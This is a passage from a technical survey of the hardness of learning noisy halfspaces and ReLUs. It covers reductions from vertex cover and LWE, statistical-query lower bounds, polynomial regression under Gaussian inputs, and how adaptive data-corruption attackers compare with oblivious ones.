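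The proof by Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues starts from vertex cover. In a group of people, the task is to find the smallest set that includes at least one of every two people who know each other. Even telling whether a small cover exists or every cover is somewhat larger is NP-hard. The reduction turns this difference into a much bigger one (the percentages here are only illustrative):

1. Write the vertex cover problem as a system of linear equations. If there is a small cover, some solution satisfies 99% of the equations, and otherwise no solution satisfies more than 90%.
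2. Write each equation as an expression that must equal zero, and multiply the expressions in pairs. A product fails to be zero only if both factors do, so the 99% becomes 99.99%. In the other case at least 1% of the products still fail. Replacing each product of two unknowns by a new unknown makes the equations linear again.
3. Pick 500 equations at a time and add them up with random coefficients. If there is a small cover, all 500 hold at least 95% of the time, and then their sum holds too. Otherwise 99.3% of the groups contain a failing equation, which almost always spoils the sum. The gap is now 95% against about 1%.
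4. Replace each equation by two inequalities, which say that the expression is just above −δ′ and just below δ′ for some tiny δ′. Each inequality becomes a labelled point, with the unknowns as the weights of a halfspace. If the equation holds, both points are on the correct side. If it fails by more than δ′, exactly one is.

So either some halfspace is correct on at least 97.5% of the points, or none is correct on more than about 50.5%. Repeating steps 2 and 3 brings these figures as close to 100% and 50% as desired. A fast algorithm that found a halfspace correct on 51% of the points whenever one correct on 97.5% existed would also solve the hard cases of vertex cover.

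In *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*, Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010) showed that finding a halfspace correct on slightly more than half of the examples remains NP-hard even when a conjunction, which is simpler than a halfspace, fits nearly all of them. They choose positive and negative examples whose first four moments match. If a halfspace spreads its weight over many coordinates, the weighted sum has almost the same distribution for both labels. If it concentrates its weight on a few, those coordinates reveal part of the solution to the NP-hard problem used in the reduction.

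Fitting a single ReLU, which outputs max(0, w·x), is another linear program when the data is clean, because a positive label y gives the equation w·x = y and a label of 0 gives w·x ≤ 0. With corrupted labels, the usual aim is to minimise the total squared error, which is also NP-hard, again by a reduction from vertex cover. The reduction gives each person i a weight wᵢ and an example with a 1 in that person's coordinate, zeros elsewhere and the label 1. For every two people who know each other, it adds many copies of an example with a 1 in both coordinates and the label 0.

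The copies greatly increase the error when wᵢ + wⱼ is positive, so at most one of the two weights can be noticeably above zero. Each person whose weight is zero or less adds 1 to the squared error, since the ReLU outputs 0 instead of 1. These people form a vertex cover. Conversely, giving weight −1 to the members of a cover and 1 to everybody else yields an error equal to the size of the cover. With enough copies, the smallest error is therefore almost exactly the size of the smallest cover. Manurangsi and Reichman proved in 2018 that even approximating the smallest error is NP-hard.

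### When the learner may output anything

These NP-hardness results apply only to learners that must output a halfspace or a ReLU. When there is no small vertex cover, no halfspace is correct on more than 50.5% of the points, but some other function may fit them all, as a lookup table always does. A learner that can output such functions may do well whether or not there is a small cover, so we can't use its success to tell whether one exists. A defender who wants an accurate spam filter doesn't need it to be a halfspace. *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (2017) extends the NP-hardness to learners that output the sign of a polynomial of any fixed degree. Nobody has extended it to arbitrary hypotheses, and there is some evidence that the usual techniques can't.

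To rule out every kind of hypothesis, a reduction needs a second case with coin-toss labels, as in the reduction from learning with errors (LWE). Daniely gets such labels from random XOR formulas. An XOR formula has N unknown signs, each +1 or −1, and a list of constraints that each give the product of K of them, such as s₃·s₈·s₂₁ = −1 for K = 3. If the constraints are random, no assignment satisfies many more than half of them. The problem is to tell a random list from one in which some assignment satisfies, say, 99%. If an assignment satisfied all of them, Gaussian elimination would find it. With a constant fraction of errors, the best algorithms Daniely knew of needed about N^(K/2) constraints, and he assumes that efficient algorithms fail when there are far fewer.

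This becomes a learning problem if the input describes which signs a constraint multiplies and the label is the product given in the constraint. If the list is random, the labels are coin tosses. Otherwise, multiplying the K signs from the secret assignment gives the correct label 99% of the time, but this product is not a halfspace.

Daniely gets around this by noting that the product depends only on the sum of the signs. For K = 100, the sum lies between −20 and 20 about 96% of the time. The sum is always even, so it has 21 possible values in that range, and a polynomial of degree 20 can give the right answer at each of them. In general, a degree of about √K log K is enough. Expanding the polynomial gives a weighted sum of products of the original coordinates, so treating each product as a new coordinate turns the polynomial into a halfspace in a much higher dimension d. This requires the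 constraints to look random enough, which the reduction checks first. For large enough K, the XOR problem still seems hard even when the number of constraints exceeds any chosen power of d, so more data doesn't help an efficient learner.

A further step takes majority votes over groups of constraints, which reduces OPT to any constant above zero. Under Daniely's assumption, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee an error below 1/2 − 1/d^c, for any constant c, even if some halfspace is wrong on only 0.1% of inputs. Earlier results for unrestricted learners had only ruled out matching OPT, and left open the possibility of an algorithm with error 1.001 times OPT. Daniely also proved a version for SQ algorithms that needs no assumption.

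Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, reached the same conclusion by assuming that the lattice problems behind LWE are hard. His examples use points from continuous LWE in ℓ dimensions, which lie in thin layers along a secret direction w. For ℓ = 100, the positive examples could lie in layers 0.05 standard deviations apart, with the negative examples in layers halfway between them. Under the hardness assumption, no efficient algorithm can tell these labels from coin tosses.

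Anyone who knows w can tell an example's label from its layer. A polynomial in w·x that changes sign between neighbouring layers also gives the label, but it has finite degree, so it must eventually stop alternating. If it stops three standard deviations from the centre and labels everything beyond that +1, it is wrong only on the negative examples out there, about 0.13% of the data. As in Daniely's proof, making each product of coordinates a new coordinate turns the polynomial into a halfspace. This creates so many coordinates that an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in d can run for far more than polynomial time in ℓ. Tiegel therefore has to assume that the lattice problems take nearly exponential time, but he only has to assume they are hard on some lattices, whereas Daniely has to assume that random formulas are hard.

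Both results also hold when OPT shrinks as d grows, as long as it shrinks more slowly than any power of 1/d. They therefore come fairly close to (log d)/d, the level at which efficient learning becomes possible. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren note that the problem is similarly hard for ReLUs with arbitrary inputs, even if the learner has to meet only a weak error guarantee.

### Labels that are wrong only some of the time

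In Tiegel's construction, the best halfspace makes mistakes only in the outer layers, where it gets every negative example wrong. This can't happen under Massart noise, where the attacker chooses the probability η(x) that each input x gets the wrong label, but can't raise it above some η below 1/2. If η is 10%, the attacker may leave most inputs alone and flip labels in one region 10% of the time, but every input still has the correct label at least 90% of the time. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (2025) points out that an error rate that varies between inputs is more realistic than a uniform one, even when the errors are innocent. People who label emails, for instance, will make more mistakes on ambiguous ones.

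Efficient algorithms for learning halfspaces with uniform random label flips have existed since the 1990s. They rely on knowing the average effect of the noise on each label, which the learner doesn't know under Massart noise. Sloan asked in 1988 whether efficient learning was possible in a model equivalent to Massart noise. Three decades later, no known efficient algorithm could guarantee even 49% error when η, the maximum flip probability, was 1%.

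Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm with error η + ε. It uses a convex price that charges 1 − λ per unit of distance from the hyperplane for a misclassified example and pays back λ per unit for a correct one, with λ close to η. If a halfspace with weights w is wrong about the label at x with probability err(w, x), the average price at x is

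(err(w, x) − λ) · |w·x|.

For the true halfspace, err(w, x) is η(x), which is at most η. If λ is slightly above η, the true halfspace therefore has negative loss everywhere, so the halfspace with the lowest average loss must have a negative average too. That halfspace may still be wrong on most inputs, as in the example with ten distant points. But there must be some distance T such that its average error on inputs farther than T from its boundary is below λ, because otherwise its average loss could not be negative.

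The algorithm finds T from the data, keeps the halfspace for inputs farther than T from its boundary, and starts again on the rest. The result is a list of halfspaces, which is not itself a halfspace. Each one classifies the inputs far enough from its own boundary and passes the others to the next. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos also prove that, for any convex loss, minimising that single loss over all inputs can do no better than guessing in the worst case.

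An error of η is a good guarantee if the attacker flips labels at the full rate everywhere, since OPT is also η. But if η is 10% and the attacker flips labels at that rate on only 1% of the inputs, OPT is 0.1% while the guarantee is still 10%. A learner with unlimited computing time could get within ε of OPT using a number of examples proportional to d/ε².

Diakonikolas and Kane (2020), in *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, showed that efficient SQ algorithms can't close this gap. The algorithms' error is at least a constant fraction of η in the worst case, even when OPT shrinks almost as fast as a power of 1/d. As η approaches 1/2, the bound approaches η. The proof uses a hidden direction along which the positive and negative examples each nearly match many moments of a Gaussian. A halfspace in the original space could not separate two such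 sets, because the low moments almost determine its average over each set. Here too, the labels follow the sign of a polynomial, which becomes a halfspace in higher dimensions. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2022) proves a similar bound for all polynomial-time algorithms, assuming that LWE is hard.

Without restrictions on the inputs, limiting how often each label can be wrong lowers the error that efficient learners can guarantee from about 1/2 to about η, but not to OPT. To do better, most research on noisy halfspaces has assumed that the inputs follow a well-behaved distribution, as *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) describes.

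## Do Gaussian inputs make halfspaces and ReLUs easy?

Gaussian inputs make both problems easier, but how much easier depends on how close to OPT the learner has to get. Suppose the inputs are drawn from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions and the attacker can change only the labels. For any fixed ε, a learner can get within ε of the best halfspace's error in time polynomial in d, which appears to be impossible for arbitrary inputs. But the exponent of d grows like 1/ε², and there is strong evidence that efficient algorithms can't do much better. A learner that accepts an error of a constant multiple of OPT can run in time polynomial in both d and 1/ε.

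### Fitting a polynomial

Kalai, Klivans and colleagues (2006), in *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces*, gave the first algorithm of this kind, L1 polynomial regression. It has three steps:

1. Choose a degree k and replace each input by the list of all products of at most k of its coordinates. For two coordinates and k = 2, the list is 1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂, x₂².
2. Find the weighted sum p(x) of these products whose average distance |p(x) − y| from the labels is smallest.
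3. Find the threshold t between −1 and 1 that gives the fewest mistakes on the sample, and label an input +1 if p(x) is at least t.

Step 2 is a linear program with one unknown for each weight and one unknown eᵢ for each example. It minimises the sum of the eᵢ, subject to p(xᵢ) − yᵢ ≤ eᵢ and yᵢ − p(xᵢ) ≤ eᵢ. A wrong label can't make these constraints contradictory, because eᵢ can be as large as needed.

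To see why this comes close to OPT, suppose the best halfspace disagrees with 5% of the labels. It is off by 2 on each of those, so its average distance from the labels is 0.1. If some polynomial of degree k is within 0.1 of this halfspace on average, it is within 0.2 of the labels, and the polynomial found in step 2 is at least as close. If t is picked at random between −1 and 1, the classifier makes a mistake on an example only when t falls between p(x) and y, and the chance of that is at most half the distance between them. A random t therefore gives an average error of at most 10%, and the best t does at least as well. In general, a polynomial within 2ε of the best halfspace leads to an error of OPT + ε, plus a sampling error that shrinks with more data.

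Using the distance rather than its square matters because flipping a label changes |p(x) − y| by at most 2, but changes (p(x) − y)² by 4|p(x)|, which can be very large. For inputs made of random ±1 coordinates, Kalai and colleagues could guarantee only 8·OPT + ε for the least-squares version. Their analysis also applies to a support vector machine with polynomial features and no regularisation. This attacker can't use the distant mislabelled points that can ruin such a method on arbitrary inputs, because Gaussian inputs almost never lie 1,000 standard deviations from the mean.

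### How high the degree must be

A halfspace depends on x only through the number z = w·x, which is a standard Gaussian, so we only need to approximate a step function of one variable. If q(z) does this with degree k, then q(w·x) is a polynomial of degree k in x. The learner doesn't need to know w, because the linear program searches over all polynomials of degree k in x.

Pesenti, Slot and Wiedmer (2026), in *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area*, give a short way to bound the degree. For a halfspace through the origin, the step function is sign(z). First blur it, by replacing its value at z with the average of

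sign(ρz + √(1 − ρ²)·g)

over a fresh Gaussian number g, where ρ is slightly below 1. On average this moves the function by twice the probability that two Gaussian numbers with correlation ρ have opposite signs, which is 2·arccos(ρ)/π. Then expand the blurred function in Hermite polynomials. Blurring multiplies the term of degree i by ρⁱ, so dropping every term above degree k moves the function by at most ρ^(k+1).

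With ρ = 0.962, blurring costs 0.176, and dropping all terms above degree 96 costs another 0.023. The total is just under 0.2, which is the distance allowed for ε = 0.1. For smaller ε, the blurring cost is proportional to √(1 − ρ), so 1 − ρ must be of order ε², and k must be of order log(1/ε)/ε² before ρ^k is small. An earlier construction removes the logarithm, and no polynomial of degree lower than order 1/ε² is close enough. (The original analysis by Kalai and colleagues gave 1/ε⁴, because it bounded the squared distance first and then converted. Pesenti and colleagues show that, for halfspaces through the origin, the polynomial in that analysis was nearly optimal and only the bound was loose.)

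There are roughly d^k products of at most k coordinates, so the algorithm needs d^O(1/ε²) examples and about as much time. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, with the hidden constants set to one, this is 100¹⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰. The exact number of products of degree up to 100 is smaller, about 10⁵⁹, but that is no more practical. A learner with unlimited time needs on the order of d/ε² examples, here 10,000. Even ε = 0.25 would take degree 16 and about 10¹⁹ products. (At ε = 0.1 and d = 100, polynomial regression is no faster than trying a fine grid of directions. It has the advantage only when ε is well above 1/√d.)

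L1 regression outputs a thresholded polynomial rather than a halfspace. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) gives a learner that outputs a halfspace with error OPT + ε by fitting a polynomial and then searching a grid of halfspaces. Nobody has found a fundamentally different method, and Pesenti and colleagues still describe L1 regression as effectively the only choice for this kind of guarantee.

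### Labels in stripes

Until 2020, the best lower bound for Gaussian inputs was d^Ω(log(1/ε)), which holds if parities of a few coordinates are hard to learn from noisy labels. At ε = 0.01, the logarithm is about 5 and 1/ε² is 10,000, so the bound did not rule out a much faster algorithm. Two groups then independently proved much stronger bounds for SQ algorithms.

*Near-Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLUs* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Zarifis, 2020) uses labels that form stripes along a secret direction v. For example, with z = v·x, the label y could be +1 if z is between 0 and 1.177 or below −1.177, and −1 otherwise. The averages of y, yz and yz² are then all 0, as they would be if the labels were coin tosses. Yet the halfspace that predicts +1 when z is positive is wrong on only 24% of inputs.

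Diakonikolas, Kane and Zarifis prove that k boundaries between stripes are enough to make the averages of y, yz, …, yz^(k−1) all vanish. By the hidden-direction argument, an SQ algorithm then needs about d^Ω(k) queries or a tolerance finer than d^−Ω(k) to do noticeably better than guessing. Some halfspace must still do better than guessing, because the striped function equals a constant plus a sum of k halfspaces, one for each boundary. The function's correlation with itself is 1 and with the constant is 0, so its correlation with at least one of the k halfspaces is 1/k or more. That halfspace has an error of at most 1/2 − 1/(2k), so a learner whose ε is below 1/(2k) must also beat guessing. We can therefore take k of order 1/ε, which gives an SQ bound of d^Ω(1/ε).

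Goel, Gollakota and Klivans (2020), in *Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients*, reached the same exponent by a reduction. If an algorithm could find a near-optimal halfspace for arbitrary labels, one could call it repeatedly, each time with labels that reflect the current model's mistakes, and add each new halfspace to the model. This procedure would learn small two-layer neural networks already known to be hard for SQ algorithms. An SQ learner for halfspaces therefore needs either a tolerance of d^−Θ(1/ε) or a number of queries exponential in a power of d. For fixed ε, this number of queries is far larger than the one in Diakonikolas, Kane and Zarifis's bound. The method also covers any unit whose output is not a polynomial of its input.

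That left a gap between 1/ε and 1/ε² in the exponent. *The Optimality of Polynomial Regression for Agnostic Learning under Gaussian Marginals* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) closed it by showing that finding the hardest labels and finding the best polynomial are dual problems. In the example with the boundary at 1.177, the polynomial of degree at most 2 closest to sign(z) is the straight line 0.85z, at an average distance of 0.52. The striped labels are +1 where sign(z) is above this line and −1 where it is below. Their correlation with sign(z) is also 0.52, so the halfspace is wrong on 24% of inputs.

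In general, let f be the halfspace and let y be labels whose average against every polynomial of degree below k is zero. Subtracting any such polynomial p from f doesn't change its correlation with y, so

average of y·f = average of y·(f − p) ≤ average of |f − p|.

The labels' correlation with f therefore can't exceed the error of the best low-degree polynomial approximation to f. By linear-programming duality, some labels attain this limit. So if no polynomial of degree below k comes within 2ε of the halfspace, there are labels for which the halfspace beats guessing by ε but an SQ algorithm needs a tolerance of d^−Ω(k) or exponentially many queries. The required degree is of order 1/ε², which gives an SQ lower bound of d^Ω(1/ε²) and matches the running time of L1 regression. The same theorem applies to most natural classes of classifiers on Gaussian data, including intersections of halfspaces,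 so whenever polynomial regression is slow for such a class, every SQ algorithm is slow too.

### Hardness for every algorithm

Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren prove a bound that doesn't depend on the SQ model, assuming that LWE takes nearly exponential time. For any constants c > 0 and α < 2, and any ε below 1/(log d)^(1/2+c), a learner with error OPT + ε needs time at least

d^Ω(1/(ε√log d)^α),

or 2^(d^0.99) if that is smaller. The second figure is there because exhaustive search always works in time not much more than exponential in d.

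The reduction turns LWE samples into labelled Gaussian data as follows:

1. Convert LWE into a version whose secret has only r non-zero entries, each 1 or −1.
2. Convert that into continuous LWE, with its Gaussian points x and numbers b. If there is a secret direction w, b is w·x plus a little noise, reduced modulo a period T of order 1/√(r log d). Otherwise b is random.
3. Keep x as it is, and label it +1 if b is at most T/2 and −1 otherwise.

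The inputs are therefore exactly Gaussian in both cases. The labels are coin tosses if there is no secret, and form stripes of width T/2 along w if there is one. Some halfspace must then beat guessing when there is a secret. For example, with T = 0.3, suppose one halfspace predicts +1 when w·x is above 0.05 and another predicts +1 when w·x is below 0.1. Between 0.05 and 0.1, both predict +1, which is correct unless the noise is unusually large. Outside that slab they give opposite predictions, so exactly one is right. The slab holds about 2% of the inputs, so the two error rates add up to about 98%, and one of them is at most about 49%.

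The advantage over guessing is proportional to T, so ε can be of order 1/√(r log d), which makes r of order 1/(ε² log d). Trying every secret with r non-zero entries takes about d^r steps, and under the LWE assumption no algorithm can reduce this to d^(r^β) for any β below 1. Substituting for r gives the exponent in the theorem, with α = 2β. The secret must be sparse because an ordinary one would make T about 1/√d, and the theorem would then apply only to values of ε that small.

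The factor √log d weakens the bound at moderate sizes. For d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01, the exponent is about 700 if α is close to 2 and the constants are one, compared with 10,000 for L1 regression. For a fixed ε the theorem gives no lower bound, and no superpolynomial bound could hold, since L1 regression then runs in time polynomial in d. Only the SQ bounds show that the exponent must grow as the fixed ε gets smaller.

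The slab argument requires halfspaces that don't pass through the origin. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, removed this requirement by directly calculating how well the halfspace w·x > 0 agrees with the stripes. Under the same LWE assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an excess error of 1/(log d)^(1/2+c), even for halfspaces through the origin. The best known polynomial-time algorithms achieve any constant excess error, and quasi-polynomial-time algorithms can reach an excess error of 1/√log d.

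These bounds apply to a learner that cannot choose its examples. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) cites an algorithm that can also choose inputs and request their labels. Its running time is poly(d/ε) + (1/ε)^O(1/ε⁶), so the exponent of d no longer grows as ε shrinks. However, at ε = 0.1 the second term is 10^1,000,000 if the constant in its exponent is 1.

### ReLU regression

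ReLU regression is the corresponding problem for numerical labels. A ReLU unit computes max(0, w·x − t). The squared loss of a hypothesis h is the average of (h(x) − y)², and OPT now stands for the smallest squared loss of any ReLU unit with weights w of length at most 1. The learner tries to find a hypothesis, which need not be a ReLU, with squared loss at most OPT + ε.

With numerical labels, OPT depends on both how many labels the attacker changes and how far it moves them. If it moves 1% of the labels by 0.1, the true unit's loss rises from 0 to 0.0001. If it moves them by 10, the loss rises to 1. For comparison, a hypothesis that always outputs 0 has a loss of 0.5 on clean labels when the true unit has t = 0 and w of length 1. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren assume that the labels are bounded, which limits this damage.

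Polynomial regression also works for ReLUs, and because OPT is defined by squared error, ordinary least squares is enough. A ReLU is continuous, while a halfspace has a jump, so a ReLU is easier to approximate with polynomials. If ε is the excess in the square root of the loss, a degree of order 1/ε^(4/3) suffices. At ε = 0.1 this degree is about 22, compared with 100 for halfspaces, again with constants set to one.

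Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues show that the exponent 1/ε^(4/3) is optimal for correlational SQ algorithms, which can query only averages of the label times some function of the input. Gradient descent on the squared loss is of this type. General SQ algorithms can also query other statistics, such as how often the label falls in a certain range, and the lower bound for them is d^Ω(1/ε). It isn't clear whether these extra queries help. The d^Ω(1/ε) bound is still a large improvement on those in the two papers from 2020, whose exponent for ReLUs was only about (1/ε)^(1/36).

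The LWE reduction uses the same striped ±1 labels as for halfspaces. If they are coin tosses, no hypothesis has a squared loss below 1, which is what always answering 0 achieves. If there is a secret, some ReLU has a correlation with the labels of order T². This is weaker than the order T for a halfspace, because a ReLU changes gradually and averages over neighbouring stripes. Scaling a unit with correlation s by a factor a gives a loss of at most 1 − 2as + a², which is lowest at a = s, where it is 1 − s². The loss therefore drops by only about T⁴, and the bound is correspondingly weaker. For any c > 0 and α < 1/2, and any ε below 1/(log d)^(2+c), ReLU regression takes time at least

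d^Ω(1/(ε log² d)^α),

with the same cap of 2^(d^0.99). For d = 1,000,000, an excess loss of 0.0001 gives an exponent of about 7 if the constants are one. That is enough to show that the exponent must grow as a power of 1/ε, but it is far from the cost of the known algorithms.

### Settling for a multiple of OPT

These lower bounds use labels that are almost coin tosses when ε is small, and even the best halfspace is wrong nearly half the time. If OPT is 49%, an error guarantee of twice OPT is useless, so the bounds don't rule out fast algorithms with error C·OPT + ε for some constant C above 1. Such algorithms exist for Gaussian inputs, and they run in time polynomial in d and 1/ε.

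A very simple method achieves error nearly proportional to OPT. For halfspaces through the origin, Kalai and colleagues essentially multiply each input by its label and average the results. (They analyse inputs spread evenly over a sphere, which in high dimensions behave much like Gaussian ones.) With clean labels, the average points along w. An attacker can tilt it towards a perpendicular direction u by flipping the labels of examples that lie far out along u. Flipping 5% of the labels this way makes the resulting halfspace disagree with the target on about 9% of inputs. Flipping 1% gives 2.2%, and flipping 0.1% gives 0.27%. The ratio of disagreement to flipped labels rises from 1.8 to 2.7 as the attack gets smaller, and in general the error is of order OPT·√log(1/OPT).

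Huang and Juba cite a proof that no method that minimises a single convex penalty of the usual kind can remove this logarithmic factor, even with Gaussian inputs. The algorithms that remove it either minimise a non-convex penalty or refit the halfspace repeatedly, concentrating on examples near the current boundary. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* (2026) extends the constant-factor guarantee to all halfspaces under any log-concave distribution, a family that includes Gaussians and uniform distributions over convex shapes. Inputs made of yes/no features, such as which words an email contains, are harder. In 2021 Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues knew of no polynomial-time algorithm with a constant-factor guarantee for any discrete distribution.

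Constant factors are also possible for ReLUs with Gaussian inputs, but *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (2026) notes that no efficient algorithm can achieve any constant factor for arbitrary inputs. A ReLU with a high threshold is especially hard to learn because it outputs zero on almost all inputs. If only 0.1% of inputs give a non-zero output and d = 100, a learner needs about 100,000 clean labels to see 100 informative ones. A learner that can choose which inputs to have labelled needs only about 1,100, up to constants, because once it finds one informative input, it can ask about others nearby. The paper gives an efficient algorithm that comes close to this saving when the labels are corrupted.

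How much a defender loses by accepting a guarantee of C·OPT depends mostly on the size of OPT. If C is 8, the attacker flips 0.1% of the labels and a halfspace fits the clean data perfectly, the guarantee is an error of 0.8%, which is probably fine for a spam filter. If the attacker flips 5%, the guarantee is 40%, and beyond 6.25% it is no better than guessing. With unlimited computing time, the defender could keep the error against the target to 10% when 5% of labels are flipped, or to 5% with randomised labels. The factor also multiplies errors unrelated to an attack. If the best halfspace is wrong on 10% of clean email, a guarantee of 8·OPT is useless even without an attack. The constants in these theorems are also often unknown, as Daniely (2015), in *A PTAS for Agnostically Learning Halfspaces*, points out about an earlier algorithm.

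Daniely's algorithm has error (1 + μ)·OPT + ε for any μ above zero the defender chooses. Its running time is polynomial in d and 1/ε, with an exponent that grows as a power of 1/μ. If OPT is 5%, setting μ to 0.2 gives an error of about 6%. To reach the same error, L1 regression would need ε = 0.01, and so an exponent of order 10,000. If OPT is 40%, however, reaching 41% requires μ = 0.025, and most of the advantage over L1 regression disappears. Diakonikolas, Kane and Zarifis conclude from their SQ bound that this trade-off between μ and running time is essentially the best possible.

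## Does it matter whether the attacker picks which examples to corrupt?

Unlike a malicious attacker, a nasty attacker sees the whole sample before it acts and can remove examples of its choice. A learner with unlimited computing power loses a limited amount of accuracy as a result. Efficient learners might lose much more, because two general methods for building learners that tolerate malicious noise had no known counterpart for nasty noise. Blanc and colleagues found that the effect on efficient learners depends on whether they must handle every input distribution or only one.

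Of the nasty attacker's two advantages, seeing the sample first turns out to matter less.

### Seeing the sample first

An oblivious attacker decides how to corrupt the distribution before anyone draws the sample, as Huber's attacker does. An adaptive attacker has the same powers but sees the sample first. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) proved that the two are equivalent when the attacker can only add examples. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, extended this to every type of corruption, using a simple defence. If an algorithm needs n examples to succeed against the oblivious attacker, the defender collects a much larger number m, lets the attacker corrupt them, and then runs the algorithm on n of them picked at random.

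Seeing the sample allows attacks that would otherwise be impossible, but they may do no more harm. Suppose the clean data are fair coin tosses and the attacker may change half of them. An attacker who sees the tosses can turn over whichever side is rarer, making the sample all heads or all tails with equal probability. No single distribution chosen in advance produces such samples, because independent tosses that can land either way will usually be mixed. But an attacker who picks "always heads" or "always tails" at random beforehand gets the same result. One of those two choices must be at least as harmful as the average of both, so the attacker gains nothing here by seeing the sample.

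Blanc and Valiant prove that, once the learner subsamples, every adaptive attack is close to a random choice among oblivious ones. They divide the data sets the attacker might produce into cases, so that within each case the learner's n examples look like independent draws from one corrupted distribution. If the cases are too broad, the draws still depend on one another, as in the coin example. But if every data set is its own case, the learner draws from a list of only m points, which may be further from the clean distribution than the attacker's budget allows. Dividing the data sets by the values of a moderate number of randomly chosen examples avoids both problems. Once those values are fixed, the examples in a small random subset of the rest are nearly independent of one another.

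The defence needs m of order

n⁴(ln k)²/τ⁴,

where k is the number of things the attacker can turn an example into and τ is the change in success probability that the defender will accept. If the attacker can only flip labels, k is 2. Even then, n = 1,000 and τ = 0.1 give about 5 × 10¹⁵ examples, with the hidden constant set to one. Blanc and Valiant conclude that hiding a data set from the attacker adds little robustness, but "little" here means a polynomial factor, which can be enormous in practice.

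Some increase in sample size is unavoidable. Suppose the defender wants to estimate how many values a distribution takes, knowing that they are equally likely. If there are a million values, a sample of 5,000 will contain about 12 repeated pairs, and the defender can estimate the number of values from the number of repeats. An attacker who sees the sample can delete one example from each pair, or about 0.25% of the data, which makes the number of values look much larger. An oblivious attacker can't do this because it doesn't know which values will repeat. In general, with N values, the defender needs about √N examples against an oblivious attacker who deletes data and about N against an adaptive one.

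The equivalence can also fail if an example can take infinitely many values. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) shows that some classes of distributions can be learned when an oblivious attacker adds points but not when an adaptive attacker does. Data stored with finite precision avoid this problem, although k can still be very large.

An adaptive attacker, which sees the sample first, can do harm even if it adds only correctly labelled examples. Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026), in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, study an algorithm whose error on clean data is within a factor of two of the best possible. The algorithm relies on a new input being interchangeable with the training inputs. By adding n well-chosen examples to n clean ones, an adaptive attacker can raise the algorithm's expected error to 25%, even for a class of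 VC dimension 1. An oblivious attacker can't do this, however many correct examples it adds.

ERM is safe from both attackers because the target still fits every example. With VC dimension v, its error is at most of order (v/n) log(n/v), compared with v/n for the best learners on clean data. For v = 10 and n = 10,000, these rates are 0.7% and 0.1%, up to constants. Subsampling does not help close this gap because, as Larsen and colleagues point out, even a logarithmic increase in the sample size would cancel the advantage over ERM.

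### Removing examples when any distribution is possible

A malicious attacker is only partly adaptive, and Blanc and Valiant show that it is also equivalent to Huber's attacker, up to polynomial factors. The important remaining difference between malicious and nasty noise is that a nasty attacker can remove examples, which also makes the mean of a Gaussian harder to estimate efficiently.

For classifiers that must work on every input distribution, removal costs accuracy but does not make learning infeasible. Suppose a learner has error at most e under malicious noise at rate η. If the attacker deletes every invoice from the spam filter's training data, the remaining clean emails are simply a sample from another distribution, one without invoices. The learner's guarantee covers that distribution too, so its error on the remaining kinds of email is at most e. In the worst case it is wrong on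 everything the attacker removed, which gives a total of

e(1 − η) + η.

Blanc and colleagues turn this into a theorem about nasty noise by passing through three intermediate attackers:

1. A learner that tolerates malicious noise also tolerates Huber contamination, because a malicious attacker can imitate Huber's by drawing its replacements from the same junk distribution.
2. By the argument about invoices, the learner then tolerates an oblivious attacker who may both remove and add a fraction η of the distribution, with the extra error just calculated.
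3. Subsampling extends this to an attacker who sees the sample and replaces a fixed number of examples.
4. In the standard nasty model, the number of replacements is random, but among m examples it exceeds its average by only about √m. A random subsample of n examples is unlikely to include any of the surplus, since the chance is about n/√m.

The resulting learner runs in polynomial time if the original one does, and its error is at most 1.01 times the value given by the formula above. At η = 0.1, the formula turns a malicious-noise error of 11.1% into 20%, and 5.6% into 15%. These are the best possible errors under nasty noise with fixed and randomised labels respectively, so the formula can't be improved in general, as Blanc points out.

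### Why a holdout set can fail

The sample size needed for subsampling grows with the fourth power of 1/τ, so making the learner fail at most once in a million runs could multiply it by 10²⁴. With clean data, the defender can make failure rare using far fewer examples, by training several models on separate parts of the data, testing them on a holdout set and keeping the best. Blanc and colleagues prove that this method can fail completely under nasty noise, because the attacker has seen the holdout set too.

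In their counterexample, the domain contains some special inputs that never occur in clean data, each of which encodes a list of ordinary inputs. The learner usually outputs a perfect model. But 5% of the time, say, it looks for a special input in its training data and outputs a model that is right on the listed inputs and wrong on all other ordinary ones. The attacker plants copies of the special input that lists the entire sample, including the holdout set. The bad models then make no mistakes on the holdout set but are wrong on 99% of new inputs. A defender who trains 20 models sees 20 perfect scores and picks a bad model about 5% of the time, as often as if it had trained only one. (All the labels in this attack are correct.)

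Blanc and colleagues avoid choosing between the models. They shuffle the data, split them into groups, train a model on each group, and classify each new input with a model picked at random, so the error is the average error of all the models. Even by corrupting all the groups together, an attacker can make this average bad only in extraordinarily rare cases. In less rare cases, a randomly picked group still looks almost like an ordinary one, so an attacker who could make the average bad could also raise the expected error of a model trained on a single group, which the learner's guarantee rules out.

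The number of groups needed is about ln(1/δ)/a², where δ is the allowed chance of failure and a is the allowed extra error. For one percentage point of extra error and one failure in a million runs, this is about 140,000 groups, up to a constant factor. That is a lot of models, but the number grows only logarithmically with 1/δ.

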